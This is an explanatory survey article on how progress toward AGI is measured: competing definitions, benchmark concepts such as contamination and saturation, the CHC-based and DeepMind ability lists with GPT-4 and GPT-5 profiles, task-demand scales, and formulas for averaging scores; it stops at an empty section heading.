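# Measuring progress toward AGI with capability checklists and benchmark targets

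## Why progress toward AGI is measured, and with what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though people disagree on the exact definition. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters try to track how far away it is. Most divide general intelligence into abilities or tasks, score AI systems on each, and follow the scores over time.

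People looking at the same systems disagree about how near AGI is, partly because they mean different things by the word. AI met some of the older definitions several years ago and still falls short of others, as George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026. That month Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both suggested that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Wording can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but even odds of full automation of labor only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the two descriptions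 to mean the same thing. Both forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026 and may well be too late.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "AGI" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, that warned of the arms races new technology might set off. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or planning a battle. They had to be able to replace people in such work, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

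The term spread by another route, a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. They wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI", and Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book described AGI partly by its ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

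Goertzel liked that the term "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the single general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The two ideas have been connected mostly in name. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to psychology's definition of it.

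### Three kinds of definition

Those early texts combined three ideas that later definitions separated: a mind comparable to a human's, a substitute for human labor, and an ability to learn new things.

The most familiar definitions of AGI compare an AI with human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks an AI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and depth of skill). Psychologists have spent a century building tests of such abilities, so this kind of definition is the easiest to turn into a list of things to score. Its weakness is the choice of which human to compare against. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that company definitions leave open whether the AI has to match the best person at each task, an average person or a random one.

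OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a similar test, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This is close to what governments and investors care about, but the evidence comes only after employers have tried the systems, and it depends on wages, law and habit as well as on the AI. For some years a definition of AGI also had contractual force. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that measures commercial success more than the AI's capabilities. The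 two firms dropped the AGI clause from their contract in April 2026, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

The best-known statement of the third idea, learning, is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to its built-in knowledge, the practice it has had, and how far the tasks depart from that practice. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. They would tie on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the program that needed fifty games is far more intelligent. His reason is that developers can produce skill at any one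 task with enough data or hand-written rules, and a score achieved that way is little evidence of how the system would cope with something else.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Chollet accepts that task performance alone is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified.

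These definitions measure different quantities, so the same system can count as AGI under one but not another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under those that require a full psychological profile or efficient learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on how many workers AI had replaced. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise is an illustration, and others might score them differently. Still, it suggests that better AI systems alone are unlikely to settle the argument.

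People also confuse how general a system is with how good it is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because users could ask them for an open-ended range of things, even if the replies were clumsy. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

### The vocabulary of measurement

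A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, a laboratory might write 200 questions about railway timetables, with an answer key. According to Chollet, benchmarks have done well in AI research because every system faces the same questions, other teams can repeat the test, and running it costs little. A capability checklist is a broader list of abilities or tasks, which evaluators grade one by one as signs of general intelligence. Reading timetables might be one item on it, along with recalling last week's conversation and noticing one's own mistakes.

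A score of 160 out of 200 means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. If 300 adults answer the timetable questions with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and 210 of them score below 160, the AI outperforms 70 percent of that group. It would probably rank lower against 300 railway clerks. For the baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A benchmark target is a score that developers or researchers set out to reach, such as 190 by the end of the year.

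Suppose the laboratory says its questions measure planning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers name, and it may be low here because a system might do well just by looking up numbers in a table. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in psychology in 1955. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between task and ability can lead to poorly supported claims, misdirected research and bad policy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues more hopefully that where many benchmarks claim to measure the same thing, such as mathematical reasoning, their separate faults should partly average out. This works for faults that differ between tests, but if training data have inflated all the scores, the average will be inflated too.

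A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If three rival systems get 198, 199 and 199 on the timetables, the test cannot rank them. Hard questions only delay saturation. In results collected by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September 2026 statements, scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

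Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies, in a system's training data. The system may then recall answers it could not have worked out. The usual defense is a held-out test, whose questions stay private so that nobody can train a system on them. Burnell and colleagues note that many of the better existing benchmarks are fully public.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. A laboratory aiming for a score of 190 on a test of timetable planning can train its system on thousands of new timetables. The score is real, since no test questions have leaked, but it is now a worse guide to the system's planning ability in general. Chollet describes this effect on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where winning programs are often too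 specialized to use on the real problem behind the contest.

### From single tests to batteries

People first hoped to measure machine intelligence with a single test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) stresses that Turing meant the game as a philosophical instrument for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that others then mistook it for an actual test. The Loebner Prize staged the game every year from 1991. A machine could do fairly well with conversational tricks. After a much-publicized contest at the Royal Society in London in 2014, Hernández-Orallo found the results not much different from what ELIZA, a simple chatbot, had managed fifty years earlier. Chollet objects that the game leaves the definition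 of intelligence to human judges, who have no definition of their own.

Chess looked more objective because a game can be won or lost. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else of interest. Hernández-Orallo credits the victory to the research team, helped by a powerful computer. People who object to such reactions call them the "AI effect", meaning that whenever a machine masters a task, critics decide the task never required intelligence. Chollet replies that we can infer intelligence from skill in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that would also serve for other things, whereas a program may owe its strength to rules its builders wrote only for chess.

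Human intelligence tests turned out to have the same weakness. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in the tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the solution, so the test in effect measured Evans's ability rather than the program's.

Psychologists give people batteries of varied tasks and use statistics to infer broad abilities from the pattern of results. They assume that the people tested have not practiced the tasks. AI researchers adopted the use of varied tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment gathered Atari video games into one test, and GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE did the same for language tasks. A trick that works on one task may fail on the next, so a battery rewards narrow tricks less than a single task does. However, developers knew all of these tasks beforehand and could prepare a system for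 each.

Chollet grades generalization by how new the tasks are. An image classifier that recognizes a cat in a new photograph shows local generalization. A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen shows broad generalization. A system that can take on entirely new kinds of tasks shows extreme generalization, which Chollet equates with general intelligence. Testing a system on new examples of a familiar task measures only local generalization. To test for more, evaluators need tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Chollet tried to provide such tasks with a set of puzzles that became the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

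Hernández-Orallo similarly distinguishes evaluating systems for what they do from evaluating them for what they can learn to do, and holds that general AI needs the second kind of evaluation. The ten-ability lists that appeared in 2025 and 2026 are attempts at this. They take their headings from research on human cognition, which Chollet had recommended using at most as inspiration.

### Two uses

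Forecasters use these measures to predict when AI will have certain capabilities, and developers and funders use them to decide what to research.

Measuring progress toward AGI can help people predict it. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a clear measure, people underestimate or overhype today's systems, and policymakers have little to plan on. When evaluators score one system after another in the same way, they produce a record that outsiders can check and a trend that forecasters can extend into predictions that may later prove wrong. The main objection is that a forecast could be right about the score and still be a poor guide to anything else. Getting from "systems will score 95 percent by 2028" to "AGI by 2028" takes a further argument that the test tracks general ability. Fletcher and Khan doubt that benchmarks usually do, because they are "closed worlds" of well-specified tasks,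 while people often show their intelligence amid conflicting goals and partial information.

Benchmarks influence which research gets done, and Chollet describes both good and bad effects. *On the Measure of Intelligence* counts goal definitions and benchmarks among the most potent drivers of scientific progress, citing the ImageNet competition in image recognition and the Grand Challenge for self-driving vehicles, organized by the US military research agency DARPA. A good measure can also show the merit of a new approach that has no immediate application and that researchers would otherwise overlook. Checklists may also help by exposing untested abilities. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). But Chollet argues that optimizing for any one set of scores leads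 to shortcuts and to neglect of whatever the scores leave out. He thinks the focus on task performance has produced systems that do their tasks well but largely lack the kind of intelligence the field set out to build. Much depends on the particular test, and on whether it is easier to raise the score by improving the ability or without improving it.

The two uses can also interfere with each other. If the laboratory with the timetables sets a target of 190 and its next system reaches it, a forecaster cannot tell from the score alone whether the system has become better at planning or has only had more practice with timetables.

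## Dividing general intelligence into a list of abilities

Grading an AI system ability by ability requires deciding which abilities there are and where each begins and ends. *A Definition of AGI* and the Google DeepMind framework of Burnell and colleagues both take their divisions from research on people. There are reasons to doubt that machine ability divides up the same way, and one group of researchers has instead based its divisions on what tasks demand.

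### How psychologists arrived at their abilities

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated test scores with a smaller number of underlying abilities.

Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, and mentally rotating shapes and folding paper. Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, as do scores on the two visual tests, but each verbal test correlates with each visual test at only 0.3. (A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.) The simplest explanation is that the four tests measure two abilities. The analyst treats each score as the person's level of one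 ability, multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. Loadings of about 0.84 reproduce the correlation within each pair, since 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. The two abilities must then correlate at about 0.43, which is 0.3 divided by 0.7. A second round of analysis can attribute that correlation to a more general factor, called g.

CHC theory has three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), several kinds of knowledge, memory and speed, as well as smell, touch and the control of movement. By the 2000s, almost all the major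 clinical intelligence tests followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly. Some psychologists criticize the theory, and the paper cites them without discussing their objections.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

The paper keeps most of the broad abilities on McGrew's list. It drops smell, touch and bodily movement because the goal is to measure the mind, not its sensors and actuators. Some movement is still tested under speed, where the system draws as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. The paper also separates storing new memories from retrieving old ones. Each of the ten resulting abilities counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent signifies AGI.

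| Ability | Points available for each part | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
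| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between them 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
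| Speed | Ten kinds of speed, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The paper describes tasks and gives examples, but it doesn't provide a dataset that can be run automatically. A person tries the tasks on the system, using the best tests available at the time, and decides whether it has earned each point. Existing benchmarks help with this decision, but passing one is usually necessary, not sufficient. Where the paper does accept a score as sufficient, the grader still has to check for memorization, for example by rephrasing the questions and seeing whether the system still gets them right.

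The scoring rules differ a good deal between abilities. In science, the grader looks at physics, chemistry and biology, and accepts the top mark of 5 on the American high-school Advanced Placement exams as evidence of proficiency. Proficiency in one subject earns one point and proficiency in two earns the maximum of two points, so a system that knew no chemistry could still get full marks. The induction test uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, a classic test in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of figures. A system gets no points if it ranks below the median of a human population, one point if it ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it ranks at the 90th or above. The grader scores the puzzles once as images and once as verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points.

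Testing long-term storage takes longer. A tester shows the system a 3,000-word story, or teaches it an invented cipher, and then gives it about 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester then asks questions in a new session, where the system can no longer see the original text. For a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, the interval is a week, and the system has to apply the preference without a reminder.

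Many of these rules are thresholds, so the score is a coarse measure of progress. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without looking anything up. A system that cuts its rate of false answers from 60 percent to 6 gets none of these points, while a further drop to just under 5 earns all four.

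Aguilera Briones separates the psychology, which originated independently of AI, from the decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and when to declare a pass. Those decisions are the authors' own, and a century of research on people does not validate them. The authors concede this about the weights and call their scheme one of many possible ones. They also acknowledge that people will grade differently, and hope readers will judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable. Readers can do this because the points are specific. Someone who thinks GPT-5 deserved more for visual reasoning can name the test it should have passed.

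### The profiles, and how old they are

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 in the table could not do at all, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5's scores are very uneven, or "jagged" as the paper calls them. It has full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, where training data are plentiful, and none for storing new memories. The paper compares this memory deficit to amnesia, because the model has to learn its context again in every interaction.

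"A Definition of AGI" recommends reporting a cognitive profile, meaning a separate score for each ability, alongside the total. It gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage, a severe handicap that the total would hide. How to average and weight the scores is a separate problem.

Later scores on this list are hard to find. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are too few to measure progress. The profiles are also out of date in places. GPT-5 got zero for adaptation, which the paper relates to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires systems to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7 percent on that benchmark in September 2026, according to the AGI Society. In October 2025, the authors thought a score of 100 percent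 on the full list was unlikely within a year. Without a newer profile, nobody can say how close the best systems came.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also arrive at ten headings, but by a different route. They draw on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, and they call the parts faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
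- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning, suppressing a habitual response and switching between tasks

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several of the basic faculties at once. Someone solving a problem has to understand it, recall what is relevant, break it into smaller goals, plan the steps and carry them out. A system could do each of these adequately when tested separately but fail to combine them, so the composite faculties get their own tests.

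Evaluation then proceeds in three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible and vary in format, since a system may do well only because it is good at multiple choice. Some should be easy for people and hard for AI. The questions should be held out, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, evaluators collect a baseline from a large sample of people. Third, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

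The framework has no points or total score, but it describes what different profiles would mean. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, though the framework calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a result. It stops at the 99th percentile because the uncertainty in the very best human score is hard to estimate. It also calls for error margins on every result, partly because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

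The profiles in the paper are all of hypothetical systems. Suitable tests for much of the list did not exist in March 2026, and Burnell and colleagues announced a public contest on the website Kaggle for writing tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps. At that point the framework had not yet been used to measure anything, though it was better designed than the 2025 list in several respects, especially in its use of private questions and a measured human sample.

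### What each list leaves out

Both lists include perception, memory, reasoning and knowledge, though DeepMind's puts knowledge under memory. Beyond these, the lists differ more than a reader might expect from their equal number of headings.

*A Definition of AGI* has no separate heading for attention or metacognition, though it covers parts of them, for instance by penalizing a system that makes up an answer when it does not know one. It splits social ability across several headings, with theory of mind worth two points under reasoning and reading facial expressions placed under vision. It leaves out negotiation, cooperation and programming. DeepMind includes all of these. It also lists deception and persuasion among the social skills, with a note that they could be harmful, so a system with a perfect profile would be skilled at deceiving people.

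Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, which makes up a tenth of the score in the other list. They agree that it matters, since a system that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But speed also depends on hardware and the network, so they would record it across all the faculties instead of treating it as a separate faculty. They mention touch and smell only briefly. Creativity has no heading because people disagree about how to measure it, though some of its components have headings. The list also omits a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, although Burnell and colleagues consider it essential to know these before anyone deploys the system.

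Neither list is meant to predict economic effects. According to DeepMind's paper, cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

### Which people to compare with

*A Definition of AGI* sets the bar at a well-educated adult but in practice uses several standards. For fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, the system has to match a typical well-educated adult. For chemistry, it needs a mark that roughly the top fifth of exam-takers achieve. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile. The paper acknowledges that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just a person with a college degree. Very few people would reach it. The examples also lean toward English speakers and Americans.

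DeepMind's percentiles make the comparison with people explicit. DeepMind wants a wide sample to capture the range of human ability. But because real-world tasks call on knowledge that people usually get from formal schooling, it requires participants to have an upper secondary education, which excludes many of the world's adults.

Even the middle of DeepMind's scale is demanding, because half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty but far fewer people are above it on all ten. If the faculties varied independently, the share would be one person in 1,024. They are correlated, so the actual share is larger, though still well under half. A system that beats the median on every faculty is therefore more evenly capable than most people. This standard is defensible if AGI means covering the range of human cognition, as it does for DeepMind, but it is a poor fit if "human-level" means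 "about as capable as an ordinary person", since ordinary people have weaknesses too.

Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample, however far apart those systems are.

### Whether human abilities fit machines

The main objection to both lists is that the research behind them studied people. This objection applies most directly to CHC theory, which is based on factor analysis. Factor analysis detects differences between people, so an ability that everyone had equally would produce no factor, however much intelligence depended on it. The abilities that do emerge go together because people have similar brains and similar schooling, which a language model doesn't have. GPT-5, for example, combines a perfect score in mathematics with no lasting memory, which would be extraordinary in a person.

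The same test result can also mean something different for a machine than for a person. Repeating random digits strains a person's working memory, so the longest string someone can repeat is informative about their mind in general, but a simple text file can hold a million digits. One of the working-memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* is to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it, which takes two lines of code. Two of GPT-4's scores don't mean what they would for a schoolchild. In 2023 it already had full marks for working memory with text, but it got zero for letters and words, where the tasks include counting the r's in "raspberry", because it processes text in small chunks and had difficulty working at that level.

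Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, think that some categories of human ability, such as "reasoning" and "comprehension", still make sense for machines, while others, such as "working memory" and "processing speed", reveal little. Running a new factor analysis on AI systems does not settle which categories to use. Human populations are stable enough for this method, but the population of AI models changes whenever companies release new ones, and analyses only months apart have found different factors.

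The makers of the lists acknowledge the problem. *A Definition of AGI* says that reasoning tests, which predict people's performance on other mental tests well, may not do so for AI, and gives this as its reason for weighting all ten abilities equally. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and that AI will have abilities people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They offer their list as a starting point for others to revise.

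The 2025 paper starts from human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to use human abilities to decide what the list should cover. If AGI means matching what people can do, a list of those abilities is the obvious place to begin, and it may remind testers of things they would otherwise forget, as it did with lasting memory. But it does not show that each heading describes a single broad ability in AI. In people, a few well-chosen tests can stand in for a whole broad ability because psychologists have found that people who do well on one part of it tend to do well on the others. Researchers would have to establish this separately for AI, and until they do, a pass on one narrow test is evidence mainly about that test. A human-based list for machines therefore needs more tests under each heading than the human original did.

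DeepMind replies that its list describes what a system accomplishes, not how. Memory is the clearest case. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but those are mechanisms of the human brain, so Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. This answers much of the objection, since a machine can use any mechanism. It doesn't establish that the faculties predict anything outside the tests, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each one relates to performance on real tasks.

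*A Definition of AGI* cannot use this reply as freely, because it considers how a system gets its results. It aims to test underlying abilities, and treats broad tasks as less reliable evidence when a system could solve them by compensating for a weakness. The same behavior can therefore count differently on the two lists.

### Whether a workaround should count

"A Definition of AGI" (2025) calls the use of a strong ability to cover for a weak one a "capability contortion". Its main example is the use of working memory in place of long-term storage. Developers have made models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, very large. A company can put an entire codebase or months of correspondence into the window each time, and the model will seem to remember them. The paper argues that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when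 a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. It suggests that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web and passes the results to the model. This reduces false answers, but they argue that it also hides two defects: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing store of its own experiences. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly describes models as using long context and retrieval to fake persistence. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent.

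Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and it may not be possible to separate the parts. A result for the model alone would also misrepresent the product that people use. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching. They suggest deciding case by case whether to allow such tools, and giving human participants the same ones. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still would not measure memory, because the people would be searching too.

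A reasonable way to decide whether a workaround counts as an ability is to ask whether it fails where the real ability would not. Someone with severe amnesia can keep appointments using a notebook but would have trouble learning a trade from one. By this standard, the memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* are well chosen. One of them teaches the system a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of dataset, then checks after a week's worth of experiences whether the system applies it when given such a dataset. If a system passed many tests like that using stored notes, it would be hard to say what it lacked, at least for someone interested in what it can do. It would still count against the system if the notes made every answer slow or let errors accumulate.

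The paper's rules require a new session and forbid external tools, giving internet search as the example. They do not quite settle whether a file of notes that the product itself writes and reads counts as part of the system. Many people would say it does, and others would call it a tool. Two careful graders could therefore differ by up to ten points on the same system.

Benchmark scores can also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. The higher score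 is arguably the better guide to what OpenAI's system can do, since people also remember their reasoning between moves. The lower score is better for comparing companies, so quoting only one of them implies a position on whether the adapter's support should count.

### Starting from what tasks demand

Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by describing questions before they describe systems. They wrote 18 scales, each for one thing that a question can demand. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modeling other minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, since a system may have memorized a familiar one, and how much time it takes, since ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. They separately rate how hard the answer is to guess.

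Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with written descriptions and sample questions for every level. A story in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has secretly moved may be level 4 for modeling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

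They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot how often the model succeeds at each level. The success rate falls along an S-shaped curve, which has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The open model Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Padding the set with hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40 but left the ability at 4.3. Testers tracking progress can therefore add harder questions later without making the old results meaningless. An ability also does not depend on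 which other models were in the study, unlike the results of a factor analysis.

The ratings exposed faults in existing benchmarks. A civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other abilities rated, so a low score could have many causes. Several tests of reasoning about time contained only easy questions. In a comparison of models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at modeling other minds. That last result is tentative because only about 300 questions tested the ability.

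The more important test was whether a question's 19 ratings could predict if a model would answer it correctly. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to make this prediction. They scored it by how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On questions from familiar tasks, the program averaged 0.84. A language model specially trained on the text of the questions scored the same but took far more computing. When entire tasks were held back from training, the program fell only to 0.81, against 0.79 for the language model and 0.74 for another method that used the text but needed less computing. When entire benchmarks were held back, the program fell to 0.75 and the other two methods dropped much further.

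So the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over from one task to another. A benchmark average does not, because it gives every question the same chance of success, whether the question is easy or hard. In separate work, *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

The tasks were new only to the program making the predictions, though, and the AI models may have been trained on similar ones. The questions were all text, and few required interaction or long-term planning. They were also too easy for the strongest models, which still succeeded fairly often at level 5. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, got 84 percent of them right. The predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models like o1, and today's systems are far stronger, so the scales would need many harder questions to be useful for them.

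The scales still draw partly on human psychology. They were adapted from a list of 14 abilities based on research into people, animals and AI, with some abilities removed or split to suit language models. Some of the scales also overlap. Questions that required forming new concepts nearly always required critical thinking too, and the correlation between some of these scales was above 0.8. Here, though, a scale is justified only if it helps predict which questions a system will get right. Six of the scales predicted this almost as well as the full set, so a list for forecasting success on such questions could be much shorter than one meant to cover the human mind.

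## Combining many scores into one number

Ten separate scores are hard to track over time, so researchers often combine them. Some average each system's scores on a fixed list of tests, which works only if every system has taken every test. Others estimate one underlying level of capability from whichever tests each system has taken. Both methods rely on assumptions that can substantially change the result.

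### What an average assumes

*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 at 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent. The zero is for storing long-term memories. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of these scores is 57 percent.

An arithmetic mean gives equal credit for equal gains in any ability. GPT-5 could add one point to its total by raising its general knowledge score from 90 to 100 or its memory storage score from 0 to 10. A high score in one ability can also fully offset a low score in another.

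Other averages limit this. The generalized mean of n scores is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and the exponent p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. With p = 0.5, it takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. GPT-5's roots average about 7.0, so its score is about 49. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so GPT-5 gets 0. Negative exponents give low scores even more weight, and as p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

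| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 10 | A system with 50 on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Generalized mean (p = 0.5) | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 37 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The same small gain in memory storage raises the arithmetic mean by one point and the geometric mean by 49. The last column shows an imaginary system that scores 50 on every ability. GPT-5 scores higher than this system under the arithmetic mean but lower under every other rule in the table, so the choice of rule can decide which of two systems looks closer to AGI.

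The right rule depends on how many abilities each task needs. If each task needed only one, and tasks were spread evenly over the ten abilities, the arithmetic mean would be the natural choice. A system without memory would fail a tenth of the tasks, and the rest would be unaffected. If every task needed all ten, a system missing one ability would fail every task, and a rule based on multiplication would be more accurate. Real work is a mixture, since translating a letter takes no lasting memory but managing a building project for a year does.

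### Penalizing weak spots

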